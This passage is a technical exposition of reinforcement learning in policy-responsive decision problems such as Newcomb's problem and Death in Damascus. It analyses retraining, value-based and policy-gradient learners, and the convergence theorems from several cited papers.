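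Since there are no rewards, the learner only tries to spread its visits evenly. When left is the exit and γ = 0.9, it does this best by turning left 19% of the time, because taking the exit at once would put nearly all its visits on the ring road. The town then makes right the exit, so the best response is to turn left 81% of the time. That makes left the exit again, and the cycle never ends. Changing λ has no effect, because it only multiplies the whole objective by a constant.

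The proof mistakenly uses a bound on the multipliers h(s) that does not depend on λ. The multipliers grow with λ, which cancels the extra damping that a larger penalty is supposed to provide. This mistake is more serious than the missing multipliers for negative visits, because changing the constants could not repair it. Mandal and Radanović use a bound that grows with λ, so they need the extra condition. The mistake has no effect when only the rewards respond to the policy, as in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, because the size of h matters only if the transitions change.

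A strong penalty can reduce a learner's overreaction to changing rewards, but it may not help when the learner's policy changes which states its actions lead to.

### A predictor of adjustable strength

The bounds above become useful only at very low sensitivity, but a stable policy may be optimal well beyond that range. To see this, let the opaque box in Newcomb's problem hold c when the predictor fills it, instead of 10. Taking one box now earns cp on average and taking both earns 5 + cp, so the performative value is

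V(p) = 5 + (c − 5)p

Taking both boxes is the only stable policy for every c, and it is always worth 5. It is also optimal when c < 5. When c = 5, every policy is worth the same. When c > 5, the optimal policy always takes one box, and the stable policy is worth c − 5 less. With the original puzzle's payoffs of $1,000 and $1 million, the difference is $999,000.

A less accurate predictor has the same effect as a smaller c. If the box holds 10 and the predictor has accuracy α, the strength of the response is c = 10(2α − 1). This equals 5 at the threshold accuracy of 0.75 found earlier.

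For the car company, c is the value a reputation for pressing on adds at each junction, and 5 is the gain from giving way in any given traffic. If other drivers were less attentive and the reputation were worth 3 instead of 10, retraining would find the best policy, even though the traffic would still respond to the car.

The bounds in the theorems do not reflect this change at c = 5. Here ε_r equals c, so Theorem 1 requires λ above 24c, and the error bound in Theorem 4 is 12c. The shortfall can be at most 5, so this bound is informative only when 12c < 5, or c below about 0.42. For c between 0.42 and 5, the stable policy is optimal, but Theorem 4 gives no useful bound on its shortfall.

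In part of that range, following the theorem lowers the learner's reward. At c = 1, a learner without a penalty switches to taking both boxes after one round and earns 5, the most that any policy can. With λ just above 24, it takes one box about 40% of the time and earns about 3.4. Small gradient steps converge without a penalty in both worked examples, so they would avoid this loss.

### Which environments are safe for retraining

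The comparison between c and 5 extends to any number of states. Let σ be a stable policy and π an optimal one. The loss from using σ is

V^π_π − V^σ_σ = (V^π_π − V^π_σ) − (V^σ_σ − V^π_σ)

The first bracket is how much better π does in its own environment than in σ's, and the second is how much better σ does than π in σ's environment. In Newcomb's problem with c above 5, the brackets are c and 5. A stable policy σ is optimal exactly when the first bracket is no larger than the second for every other policy π.

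The second bracket can't be negative, so the first is an upper limit on the loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most η between the two environments, while the probability of any set of next states differs by at most τ. Then the loss is at most

η/(1 − γ) + γτ/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, η = 0.01 and τ = 0.001, this is 0.19, while the highest possible value is 10. If a policy is only approximately stable, we have to add its shortfall from stability. The sixth power of 1/(1 − γ) in Theorem 4 thus comes from the penalty and the proof, not from the distance between exactly stable and optimal policies.

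This gives some support to retraining in environments that respond only a little. Bell and colleagues think most real situations are like this, since most of what surrounds a self-driving car responds to its actions and not directly to its policy. A company could then retrain as if the environment were fixed and lose little, provided that retraining converges without a large penalty. But the response must have only a weak effect on the total return. At γ = 0.9, a change of 0.1 in the next-state probabilities already raises the bound to 9 out of a possible 10.

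When the response is strong, its size alone does not show whether a stable policy is good. Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus have the same sensitivity, but the stable policy is optimal only in Death in Damascus.

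## What value-based learners do when a predictor reads their policy

A value-based learner keeps an estimate of each Q-value, adjusts one estimate after every step, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In repeated retraining, by contrast, the learner deploys a policy, measures the whole environment that results, and then computes a new policy. Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners because their algorithms are well developed, while algorithms designed for NDPs would have to be built from scratch. A standard learner may also do well enough where the environment responds only partly to the policy.

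### How the learners work

Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then updates its estimate for a in s:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η (r + γ v(s′))

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new experience gets, and v(s′) is an estimate of the value of the next state. Three standard algorithms compute v(s′) differently:

- Q-learning uses the highest estimate in s′
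- SARSA uses the estimate for the action the learner actually takes in s′
- Expected SARSA uses the average of the estimates in s′, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

If the estimates for the two actions in s′ are 10 and 4, and the policy takes the first action 90% of the time, Q-learning uses 10, Expected SARSA uses 9.4, and SARSA uses either 10 or 4. The choice of rule can matter when another policy temporarily takes control. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) recounts an earlier result that Q-learning ignores such interruptions, while SARSA does not. The choice matters little for the results of Bell and colleagues, because all three rules give the same v(s′) once a learner always takes the action with the highest estimate.

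The learner also needs a rule for choosing actions. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and tries another action with probability ε. A softmax learner takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. If two actions have estimates of 10 and 9, the softmax learner picks the first 73% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.995% of the time at τ = 0.1. Unless they state otherwise, Bell and colleagues let ε or τ fall towards zero, so the learner experiments less over time. In problems with one state they normally set γ = 0, which makes the Q-value of an action its expected reward.

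### Newcomb's problem round by round

An ε-greedy Q-learner with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.5 has been taking one box for some time. Its estimates are 10 for taking one box and 7 for taking both. The predictor reads the policy before each round and fills the opaque box with probability 0.9 if the learner favours one box and 0.1 if it favours both. The table shows one possible run.

| Round | Favoured action | Action taken | Opaque box | Reward | New estimates: one box / both |
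|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One box | One box | Full | 10 | 10 / 7 |
| 2 | One box | Both (experiment) | Full | 15 | 10 / 11 |
| 3 | Both | Both | Empty | 5 | 10 / 8 |
| 4 | One box | One box | Full | 10 | 10 / 8 |
| 5 | One box | One box | Empty | 0 | 5 / 8 |
| 6 | Both | Both | Empty | 5 | 5 / 6.5 |
| 7 | Both | One box (experiment) | Empty | 0 | 2.5 / 6.5 |
| 8 | Both | Both | Empty | 5 | 2.5 / 5.75 |

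In round 2 the learner takes both boxes while the predictor still forecasts one, and the reward of 15 makes taking both look better than taking one. The learner changes its policy, the predictor changes its forecast, and in round 3 taking both boxes earns only 5. The learner then returns to taking one box, because its estimate for that action still comes from rounds when the opaque box was full.

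The learner's return to taking one box doesn't last. After the empty box in round 5, its estimate for one box is 5. Taking both boxes always pays at least 5, so the estimate for both stays above 5 and the learner now favours that option. When it experiments with one box, it usually finds the box empty because it usually takes both, which reinforces its preference.

The learner can escape two-boxing only if it tries taking one box and that box happens to be full. This happens in about one round in 100 at ε = 0.1, and one in 10,000 at ε = 0.01. Yet even at ε = 0.01, a learner that favours one box still finds it empty about once in 100 rounds. So as exploration fades, the learner switches to two-boxing more easily than it switches back. It has correctly learned that taking both boxes earns more under its current policy, but it never estimates what a policy earns.

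The high learning rate speeds up the fall because finding a single empty box halves an estimate. A learner that averages over a long record can behave quite differently, as we show later.

### The policies a learner can settle on

If a model-free learner's policies converge to a policy π, then under two conditions, Theorem 2 of Bell and colleagues implies that π is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. The learner must be greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of taking an action with a clearly inferior estimate goes to zero. Its estimates must also converge to the true Q-values of π.

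To see why, suppose that in one such state, action b is worse than the best action by δ > 0 when the agent follows π. Since the estimates converge to the true Q-values, the estimate for b is eventually at least δ/2 below the highest one. If the learner is greedy in the limit, its probability of taking b then goes to zero, so π gives no probability to b or to any other action that is worse than the best.

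Bell and colleagues also prove that Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA meet the accuracy condition in any continuous NDP, provided that the learner stores a separate estimate for each state-action pair and tries every pair infinitely often. The learning rates must also sum to infinity, so that the learner can correct any initial error, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of noise fades. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets both requirements. Because the NDP is continuous, the environment hardly changes once the policy is close to its limit, so the standard convergence proof for a fixed environment still works, with an extra error term that shrinks to zero.

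Theorem 2 also covers learners that use a neural network instead of a table, as long as the network's estimates converge to the right values. This is a strong assumption, but it is the only one the theorem makes about the network.

In Newcomb's problem, the only possible limit is therefore to take both boxes, which earns 5 per round when 10 was possible. The Coordination Game has three candidate limits, and the theorem does not determine which one the learner reaches. A learner that keeps visiting every state can converge only to a policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state. Such a policy is also stable, so every possible limit of value-based learning is also a possible limit of retraining without a penalty.

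### Why the Bellman equation fails

Most value-based methods rely on the Bellman optimality equation. According to this equation, a state's value under the best policy in a Markov decision process equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for the action that makes this total largest. Bell and colleagues note that the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem violates this equation.

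With γ = 0.9, always taking one box is worth 100. Taking both boxes once and then returning to one box is worth 15 + 0.9 × 100 = 105, because the predictor forecasts the policy and a single act doesn't change the forecast. These values are the two sides of the Bellman optimality equation. In an ordinary decision process, the gap between them would prove that a better policy exists. Here, changing the policy to take both boxes every time lowers its value to 50.

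The highest estimate in the Q-learning update comes directly from this equation. Suppose a learner always takes one box but still keeps both estimates current. SARSA would give 100 for one box and 105 for both. Q-learning would give 145 and 150, since it assumes that the learner will take the action with the higher estimate from now on and that the rewards will stay the same. No policy earns 150, which is what an agent would get by always taking both boxes while the predictor kept predicting one. Both algorithms rank taking both boxes 5 points higher than taking one, so Q-learning's inflated estimates do no additional harm here.

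### Too little exploration

Theorem 5 drops the requirement that estimates be accurate for actions the learner tries only finitely often. The argument for Theorem 2 still works for any two actions that the limit policy plays, because if one were worse, the learner would find out and abandon it. It fails for actions that the limit policy does not play, because their estimates may be outdated or guesses. So the limit policy must be weakly ratifiable, but it may not be strongly ratifiable.

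This allows a learner to keep one-boxing. Suppose it starts with reward estimates of 10 for taking one box and 0 for taking both, and experiments in round t with probability 1/(t + 1)². The probability that it never experiments is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2. So in half of all runs, it takes one box forever and never learns that taking both would have given a higher reward.

The learner's success depends entirely on its starting estimates. If they had favoured taking both boxes, a learner that explored so little would probably have kept doing so. In Death in Damascus, a learner that never tries the other city can die in the same city every time. If an optimal policy is not weakly ratifiable, even a badly informed learner cannot settle on it.

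### Problems where the policy never settles

Theorem 2 limits where a policy can converge but does not guarantee convergence. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is the even mix. An ε-greedy learner chooses one city with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, so its policy moves further from an even mix as ε falls. Bell and colleagues conclude that such a learner cannot converge if it keeps exploring. It favours one city until Death's response makes the other look better, then switches.

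Death reads the learner's current policy, which is easy to predict at any given moment, even though the learner may well spend half its time in each city over a long period, as the optimal policy does. The learner's expected reward is 20ε(1 − ε), which is 1.8 at ε = 0.1 and about 0.2 at ε = 0.01, compared with 5 for the even mix.

A softmax learner can play an even mix, because two equal estimates give equal probabilities. It is more surprising that softmax can fail too. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which action i has the expected reward

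π(aᵢ₊₁) + 4 × 13³ × π(aᵢ) × (π(a₁) − 1/4)(π(a₂) − 1/4)(π(a₃) − 1/4)

Action 1 follows action 3 in the cycle. The second term applies only while every action has a probability of at least 1/4. The only strongly ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of 1/3. Near this policy, the second term rewards whichever action the agent plays most. At probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, for instance, the three actions earn about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The learner then plays action 1 more, which moves it away from the ratifiable policy. Once any action's probability drops to 1/4, only the first term remains. Favouring action 1 then makes action 3 the best, favouring 3 makes 2 the best, and favouring 2 makes 1 the best, so the policy never settles.

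By Theorem 6, a learner's policy in this problem almost surely never converges if the learner explores infinitely often, uses the same learning rate for all actions at any given time, and makes choices that become ever more sensitive to differences between its value estimates. Softmax with a temperature that falls to zero meets the last condition. The proof also requires some randomness in the rewards, so that the estimates are never exactly equal.

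By Theorem 2, the policy could converge only to the even mix, which would require the gaps between the three estimates to shrink to zero. But near the even mix, the gaps grow on average because the favoured action earns more. Random rewards might push the gaps towards zero for a while, but the technical part of the proof shows that the gaps cannot stay there, because the same randomness keeps separating the estimates and the average drift never brings them back together.

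### The cooling experiments

Softmax learners find mixed policies in many problems. Bell and colleagues tested one on the version of Death in Damascus with 5 points for being caught in Aleppo, where the best policy flees with probability 2/3. They chose this version because the best policy in the symmetric problem is an even mix, and a softmax learner plays close to that at high temperatures anyway, so success would be hard to recognise.

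The temperature in round n was n^−α, so a larger α means faster cooling. A run counted as converged if its estimate for fleeing was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. This threshold lies between the 6.67 that fleeing earns on average at the right mix and the 5 it earns for a learner that always flees. The experiment used 20,000 trials for each value of α in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 for each value in steps of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. The learner converged reliably when cooling was slow enough. The extra trials were meant to examine a kink at α = 0.5 in the curve of convergence rate against α. The kink appeared consistently, but the paper does not explain it.

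Fast cooling fails because the learner too soon almost stops trying the action it rates lower. Suppose that after 100 rounds the estimate for fleeing is 1 higher than the estimate for staying. With α = 0.3, the learner still stays in about 1.8% of rounds. With α = 0.5, it stays in about one round in 22,000. A learner that has started to flee every time would then almost never discover that staying now gives a reward of 10. Always fleeing is weakly ratifiable, so these runs end up in the position Theorem 5 describes.

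In the other experiment, the learners did not converge. Bell and colleagues used rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who draws from the same policy as the learner, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five runs of a softmax learner with temperature 1/log t, the probability of playing rock kept fluctuating. In five runs of an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01, the learner moved from one favourite action to another, and each phase lasted longer than the one before. Both learners estimated each action's value as its average reward so far, and an average over a longer history takes longer to change. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slow-cooling softmax learners never converge in this game, but they do not prove it.

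The learner would earn far more by cycling than by converging to the only strongly ratifiable policy, which plays each move a third of the time and earns −3 per round, the lowest value of any policy. Playing one move every time earns 0, because the opponent plays the same move and every round is a draw. In every round, the ε-greedy learner plays one move with 99% probability, and its expected reward is about −0.09 whichever move that is. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a predictable player loses to an opponent who knows the policy, and some value-based learners do learn to play each move a third of the time.

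### How often each action is played in the long run

Even when a policy never converges, the share of rounds in which the learner takes each action may still converge. Bell and colleagues study these shares in one-state problems, for learners whose exploration falls to zero over time. Let q_a(b) be the expected reward of action b when the policy is to always play a. If the shares converge, three results restrict the values they can converge to.

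- Theorem 7: all actions with a positive share have the same value q_a(a), which we can call U.
- Theorem 8: if several actions have a positive share, then for each such action a, some other action b pays at least as much under the policy of always playing a, so q_a(b) ≥ q_a(a).
- Theorem 9: suppose the learner tries action b infinitely often, but its share goes to zero, and almost all experiments with b take place while the learner favours actions with a positive share. Then either q_a(b) ≤ U for some such action a, or q_b(b) < U.

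The reasoning behind all three is similar. With little exploration, nearly all plays of an action a happen while the policy chooses a almost every time, so the learner's estimate for a approaches q_a(a). If these values differed between actions, the learner would drop the lower one. If a were also strictly better than every other action while the learner played it, the learner would eventually favour a and never switch away. An action that looked good during exploration and stayed good when played regularly could not keep a share of zero.

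In Death in Damascus, q_a(a) = 0 for both cities and the other city pays 10, so the learner can divide its time between them. In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. By Theorem 7, one of these two actions must therefore have a share of 100% in the long run.

The learner need not settle on taking both boxes. While it favours one box, occasionally trying both pays 15, but regularly taking both pays only 5, which is less than the 10 from one-boxing. Theorem 9 therefore allows one-boxing a share of 100%, even for a learner that never stops exploring.

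A learner can behave this way. Suppose it estimates each action's value as the plain average of all past rewards from that action, and that after a long record of taking one box, its average for that action is near 10. Its occasional experiments with taking both boxes yield 15. When they raise the average for taking both above 10, the learner switches, finds the box empty, and gets 5, which brings that average back below 10. It then returns to taking one box, and the cycle repeats. The average for taking both stays near 10, so about half of the rewards behind it are 15s from experiments and half are 5s from the brief switches. As experiments become rare, so do the switches, and the share of one-boxing approaches 100%. Because the learner keeps switching, its policy never converges, and Theorem 2 does not apply.

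A constant exploration rate gives a similar result. With ε = 0.1 and a very small learning rate, the average dynamics have a resting point where the learner favours one box in about 83% of rounds. It earns about 8.8 per round there, compared with 5.5 for always favouring both boxes and 9.5 for always favouring one. The learner reaches this point if both value estimates start high. If the estimate for taking both boxes starts high and the estimate for taking one starts low, it can end up favouring both. When ε is above about 0.15, the resting point disappears and the learner always ends up favouring both boxes.

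### The same cycle in games

Researchers first noticed this cycle in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Newcomb's problem has the same payoff structure if we treat the predictor as a second player who makes the same choice as the learner.

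*Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) analyses two Q-learners that play each other repeatedly and have no memory of earlier rounds. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. For some starting estimates, but not all, the learners oscillated instead of settling on defection, cooperated most of the time and averaged more than the equilibrium payoff of 1.

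Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, trace the cycle to stale value estimates. While both players cooperate, exploration makes defection look good. Once both defect, their estimates for defection fall quickly because they play it constantly, while their estimates for cooperation barely change because they rarely try it. Those estimates still reflect the time when the other player cooperated, so both players return to cooperation. The two learners explore independently, but their estimates become linked because each player's reward depends on what both do. In Newcomb's problem, the link exists from the start because the predictor reads the policy itself.

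*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that the cooperative phases vanish, as they do in Newcomb's problem, once ε exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) points out that the theory assumes a vanishing learning rate and can be wrong when the rate stays positive. Under this approximation, two players who start with equal estimates keep them equal forever, but chance makes real learners' estimates diverge. A predictor that reads the policy can't diverge from the learner in this way, but random rewards can still end the cycle, as the empty box in round 5 did.

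Banchio and Mantegazza also show how to remove the cycle. If the algorithm updates all its estimates at the same speed, the learners end up playing only undominated strategies, meaning strategies that no alternative beats against every choice by the other player. In Newcomb's problem, if both estimates move towards their current values at the same speed, the gap between them approaches 5 from any starting point, and the learner takes both boxes. It therefore earns less than a learner with less accurate estimates, though it would be unwise to rely on stale estimates for good behaviour. Banchio and Mantegazza consider the change an improvement because they want to prevent collusion between pricing algorithms.

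Equal updating also occurs in fictitious play, an older model of learning in games. Each player records how often the opponent has made each choice and plays the best reply to those frequencies. The player can therefore update the value of every action, including those it hasn't tried recently. In Newcomb's problem, a player using this rule would record how often the opaque box had been full and take both boxes whatever the frequency.

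Bell and colleagues note that their convergence results resemble those for fictitious play, which can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, the counterpart of a ratifiable policy. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can also fail to converge. But game theorists have proved that it converges in some classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games and almost all games with two players and two actions each. Bell and colleagues suggest looking for similar classes of NDPs in which learners are guaranteed to do well.

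### An earlier experiment with a different predictor

Value-based learners can also learn to take one box without cycling if the predictor forecasts the action. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, framed Newcomb's problem as two underwater leaks that a robot and a human might each repair. Repairing gives the robot a payoff of −2,000 if the prediction is that the human will repair too and −4,000 if not, while not repairing gives −1,000 or −3,000. Adding 4,000 to each payoff and dividing by 200 gives 10 or 0 for repairing and 15 or 5 for not repairing, the same payoffs as in Bell and colleagues' version.

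Here the prediction matches the robot's action with a fixed probability, whatever the robot's policy. Meyer and colleagues ran a SARSA learner and a learner that averages its rewards, both ε-greedy, for 10,000 steps and averaged the results over 50 runs. Both learned to repair when the prediction accuracy was well above 0.75 and not to repair when it was well below. Near 0.75, where the two actions have almost the same expected payoff, SARSA chose more or less at random, while the averaging learner stayed closer to the action with the higher expected payoff.

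If the predictor reads the policy, the same learners could not settle on repairing. An experiment whose task is called "Newcomb's problem" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the predictor responds to.

### Learners that adjust the policy directly

Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient and model-based learners to later work. A policy-gradient learner adjusts its action probabilities directly, raising the probability of actions that were followed by high rewards. For Newcomb's problem its behaviour follows from a short calculation. If the learner sets p through a softmax with one adjustable parameter, a basic policy-gradient update changes that parameter on average in proportion to

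p(1 − p) × (10p − (5 + 10p)) = −5p(1 − p)

This is negative for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the learner drifts towards taking both boxes. The update compares the two actions under the current forecast and leaves out the effect of p on the forecast. The learner also has no stale estimate to pull it back, so on average it approaches two-boxing without cycling as an ε-greedy Q-learner does.

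The analysis by Wunder and colleagues shows the same contrast in games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a gradient learner raises its probability of defecting until it always defects, while the Q-learners can keep cooperating most of the time. In other two-player, two-action games, basic gradient learners either reach a Nash equilibrium or circle one while earning the same payoff on average.

Few experiments have tested policy-gradient or deep learners in NDPs. Aryal and colleagues cite the results on ratifiability as a reason to evaluate whole policies, and report that their agent also behaves optimally in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the Coordination Game. But the agent already has the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so these tests do not show how an agent would learn. Predictions about a deep network trained only on its own rewards are still mostly inferred from Theorems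 2 and 5, which apply only if the network's policy and estimates converge.

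## Algorithms that seek the optimal policy

A value-based learner in Newcomb's problem drifts towards taking both boxes because it compares actions with the predictor's forecast held fixed. To find the optimal policy, a learner has to compare whole policies by the return each earns once deployed. Two rounds would be enough in this problem because the returns are deterministic. Always taking one box earns 10, and always taking both earns 5.

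The comparison is harder in most environments because a learner can choose from infinitely many policies, the returns are noisy, and each trial has to last until the environment has reacted. The learner needs fewer trials if it follows the gradient of the performative value or knows in advance how the environment reacts.

### Estimating the slope from deployed returns

Chen and Huang use a zeroth-order method, which means that it needs only the values of policies and no formula for how those values change. From its current policy π, the learner picks a random direction u and deploys two policies, one shifted slightly in that direction and one shifted equally far the other way. After doing this for N directions, it combines the results:

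g = (k / 2Nδ) Σᵢ [V(π + δuᵢ) − V(π − δuᵢ)] uᵢ

Here V is the performative value, δ is the size of the shift, and k = |S|(|A| − 1) is the number of independent directions in which a policy can change. Each uᵢ has length 1, and its entries sum to zero in every state, so the shifted probabilities still add up to 1.

Suppose a learner in Newcomb's problem takes one box half the time. It tries taking one box with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, which earn 7.75 and 7.25 per round on average. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by the distance of 0.1 gives a slope of 5, so the learner should take one box more often. Comparing the two actions while keeping the probability at 0.5 would instead favor taking both boxes, because that earns 10 on average and taking one box earns 5.

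The estimate needs a lot of data. Near an even mix, the rewards 0, 5, 10 and 15 are about equally likely, with a standard deviation of 5.6. After 1,000 rounds with each policy, the measured difference of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.25. Trying 0.505 and 0.495 instead would take 100,000 rounds each for the same relative accuracy. But shifts that are too large can miss curvature in the value function, so the learner has to balance that error against the sampling error.

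The learner also has to wait for the predictor to react to a new policy before measuring the return. If the predictor's forecast has moved only a fraction κ of the way to the new policy when the learner measures, the measured slope is 10κ − 5, which is positive only if κ is above one half. A learner that measures before κ reaches one half therefore moves towards taking both boxes. For the car company that chose a driving style at random each morning, κ was 0.

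### Frank-Wolfe steps

Once it has an estimate of the slope, the learner finds the action with the highest entry of g in each state. It constructs a target policy that gives every other action a small minimum probability Δ and this action the rest. It then moves a fraction β of the way from its current policy to the target. This move, called a Frank-Wolfe step, always produces a valid policy because any weighted average of two policies is a policy.

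With Δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, a learner in Newcomb's problem that starts with a one-boxing probability of 0.5 moves to 0.549, then 0.593, and reaches 0.93 after 20 steps. The 20 steps take 40,000 rounds, since each slope estimate uses 2,000.

The minimum probability Δ leaves room for the shifts, since a policy that never takes both boxes cannot take them slightly less often. It also keeps the slope of the regularizer finite. Chen and Huang add an entropy bonus of −λ log π(a|s) at each step, which is larger for less likely actions, and its slope becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero. They prove that every stationary policy, meaning one that no small change improves to first order, gives each action at least some positive probability. The learner can therefore ignore policies below that level without missing a stationary one. In Newcomb's problem with λ = 1, the policy that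 maximizes the objective with the bonus takes both boxes 0.7% of the time and earns 9.97.

### When a stationary policy is optimal

Gradient ascent on the performative value can converge to a local optimum that is not the global one. In the Coordination Game, the performative value has slope 6p − 2, where p is the probability of *a*. A learner that starts below p = 1/3 therefore lowers p until it always chooses *b*, and it stays there with a value of 1, although always choosing *a* is worth 2. The learner accounts fully for the other player's response but fails because it considers only nearby policies.

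Chen and Huang give a condition that excludes such false peaks. With the entropy bonus included in V, they prove for any two policies π₀ and π₁ that

V(π₁) ≤ V(π₀) + (1/D) max_π ⟨∇V(π₀), π − π₀⟩ − (μ/2)‖π₁ − π₀‖²

The number D is the smallest share of discounted visits that any state can receive. The middle term measures the best first-order improvement available from π₀. If π₀ is stationary, this term is zero. If μ is also at least 0, the last term cannot raise the bound, so no policy π₁ can outperform π₀. This property is called gradient dominance.

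The proof follows a path from π₀ to π₁ that averages their occupancy measures. In a fixed environment, expected reward changes linearly along this path, and the entropy bonus lifts the value above the straight line between the endpoints' values. Changes in the transitions and rewards can lower it again. μ is a lower bound on the remaining lift. When μ is at least zero, the value never falls below the straight line, so if π₁ is better than π₀, the value rises as soon as the path leaves π₀.

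For a problem with one state, γ = 0, and rewards that change linearly with the policy, the formula reduces to μ = λ − 4√|A| ε_r. The table shows the results when λ = 4√|A| ε_r, which makes μ zero.

| Problem | λ needed | Best policy with the bonus | Its value without the bonus | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 56.6 | One box 52% of the time | 7.61 | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | 56.6 | Stay 50% of the time | 5 | 5 |
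| Coordination Game | 8.9 | *a* 53% of the time | 0.79 | 2 |

The algorithm would reliably find the policies in the third column, but two of the three are poor because such a strong bonus pulls every policy towards an even mix. In the Coordination Game, the guaranteed policy is worse than the false peak that the bonus was meant to remove. A smaller λ of 1.5 would be enough to leave a single peak there, at a policy that chooses *a* 91% of the time and earns 1.66. Newcomb's problem needs no bonus, because 5 + 5p increases up to p = 1. At γ = 0.9, however, the λ required for the guarantee rises to 566, and the best policy with that bonus takes one box 50.2% of the time.

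If the transitions respond to the deployed policy, there may be no suitable λ. The bonus makes future states more valuable, so a larger λ also increases the damage that a change in transitions can do. With two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, ε_p has to be below about 0.00024 for a suitable λ to exist, even if every policy visits both states equally often.

### An experiment outside the guarantee

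Chen and Huang compared their algorithm with repeated retraining in a simulated environment with five states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.5. The reward for each action equalled the policy's probability of choosing it, and the transitions also depended on the policy. Both algorithms started from the uniform policy and ran for 401 iterations. Retraining never left this policy, while the new algorithm improved the value both with and without the bonus.

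Retraining did not move away from the uniform policy because that policy is stable. In the environment it produces, every action earns a reward of 1/4, so the entropy bonus makes equal probabilities optimal. With the bonus, the uniform policy has a value of about 18.9. The highest possible value is about 20.6, achieved by a policy that gives one action about 92% probability in each state and splits the rest equally. Without the bonus, the uniform policy has a value of 5 and the other policy about 17.1.

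The uniform policy is also stationary for the full performative objective. A small change in the action probabilities has no first-order effect on the expected reward or the bonus, and changing the transitions has no effect while all states are equally valuable. The uniform policy would therefore be optimal if μ were at least 0, but the formula gives a μ below −79,000, even under the most favourable assumption about D.

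The algorithm therefore succeeded in an experiment where its theorem does not apply. The Frank-Wolfe step probably helped. An ordinary gradient step would stay at a point where the slope is exactly zero, but a Frank-Wolfe step always moves a fixed fraction, here 1%, towards some nearly deterministic policy. Once an action became slightly more likely, the slope pointed further towards it. The result is evidence that the method can escape a bad stable policy, but it does not test the claim that stationary policies are optimal.

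Each iteration used 1,000 random directions, so the whole run needed 802,000 policy evaluations. The computer calculated them exactly from the environment's rules, and the complete experiment took about 110 minutes on a laptop. If a car company had to wait one day for traffic to adjust to each policy, the same number of evaluations would take about 2,200 years. Most of these evaluations were unnecessary in such a small problem. A policy can change in only 15 independent directions, so 30 exact evaluations per iteration would have given the slope.

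The number of evaluations in the theorem grows as 1/ε⁴, apart from a logarithmic factor, where ε is the permitted distance from the optimum. Halving ε therefore requires about 16 times as many evaluations. Each evaluation must also be accurate to order ε², which would take 16 times as many episodes if the learner averaged independent returns, so the total data would grow about 256-fold. The amount of data actually needed is probably lower, because the analysis does not account for errors in different evaluations cancelling out.

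### Adding the reaction to the policy gradient

A learner can use fewer deployments if it knows how the environment reacts. Basu and colleagues add this knowledge to the policy gradient. They start from a performative version of the performance difference lemma. For a new policy π and an old policy σ, the change in value has three parts:

- the gain or loss from following π in the environment of σ
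- the change in rewards from one environment to the other
- the change in next-state probabilities, weighted by the values of those states under π in its own environment.

The lemma sums the last two over the states and actions that π would visit in the old environment. For the car whose willingness to yield determines how often other drivers cut in, starting on the open road, always yielding is worth 55 and always refusing is worth 100. If the car switches to refusing while drivers still expect it to yield, its value drops to −170, a loss of 225. The change in traffic offsets this loss. Under the new policy, the open road is worth 100 and the state in which someone has cut in is worth 70. Each step now leads to the open road instead of the cut-in state, which adds 0.9 × 30 = 27. Over 10 expected discounted steps this adds 270, so the switch gains 45 overall.

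For small policy changes, the lemma leads to the ordinary policy gradient plus two terms. The first is the slope of the rewards with respect to the policy's parameters, and the second is the slope of the transition probabilities, weighted by the return that follows. In Newcomb's problem, the ordinary policy gradient is −5p(1 − p), which moves the learner towards taking both boxes. Both rewards rise by 10 as p goes from 0 to 1, so the reward term is 10p(1 − p). The sum is 5p(1 − p), which moves the learner towards taking one box.

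In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy gradient can be estimated without knowing the environment's rules, because the transitions and rewards do not depend on the policy's parameters. Here the algorithm must be given the numbers that describe how the environment reacts to the policy, including the figure of 10. If its designer believed that the rewards rose by only 4, the gradient would be −p(1 − p) and the learner would converge to two-boxing. A rough estimate is enough in this problem, as long as it is above 5.

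The printed gradient formula also contains a mistake. It multiplies the slope of the log transition probability by the advantage of the current action, which does not depend on the next state. Since these slopes average to zero over the possible next states, the term does too, which contradicts the lemma. The algorithm uses the return observed after each step, which does depend on the next state, and so restores the missing effect. The paper makes a more serious error in the derivative of its transition model. If all next states have the same feature value, changing the parameter has no effect on the transitions, so the derivative should be zero, but the printed one is positive.

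### A guarantee wider than the range of values

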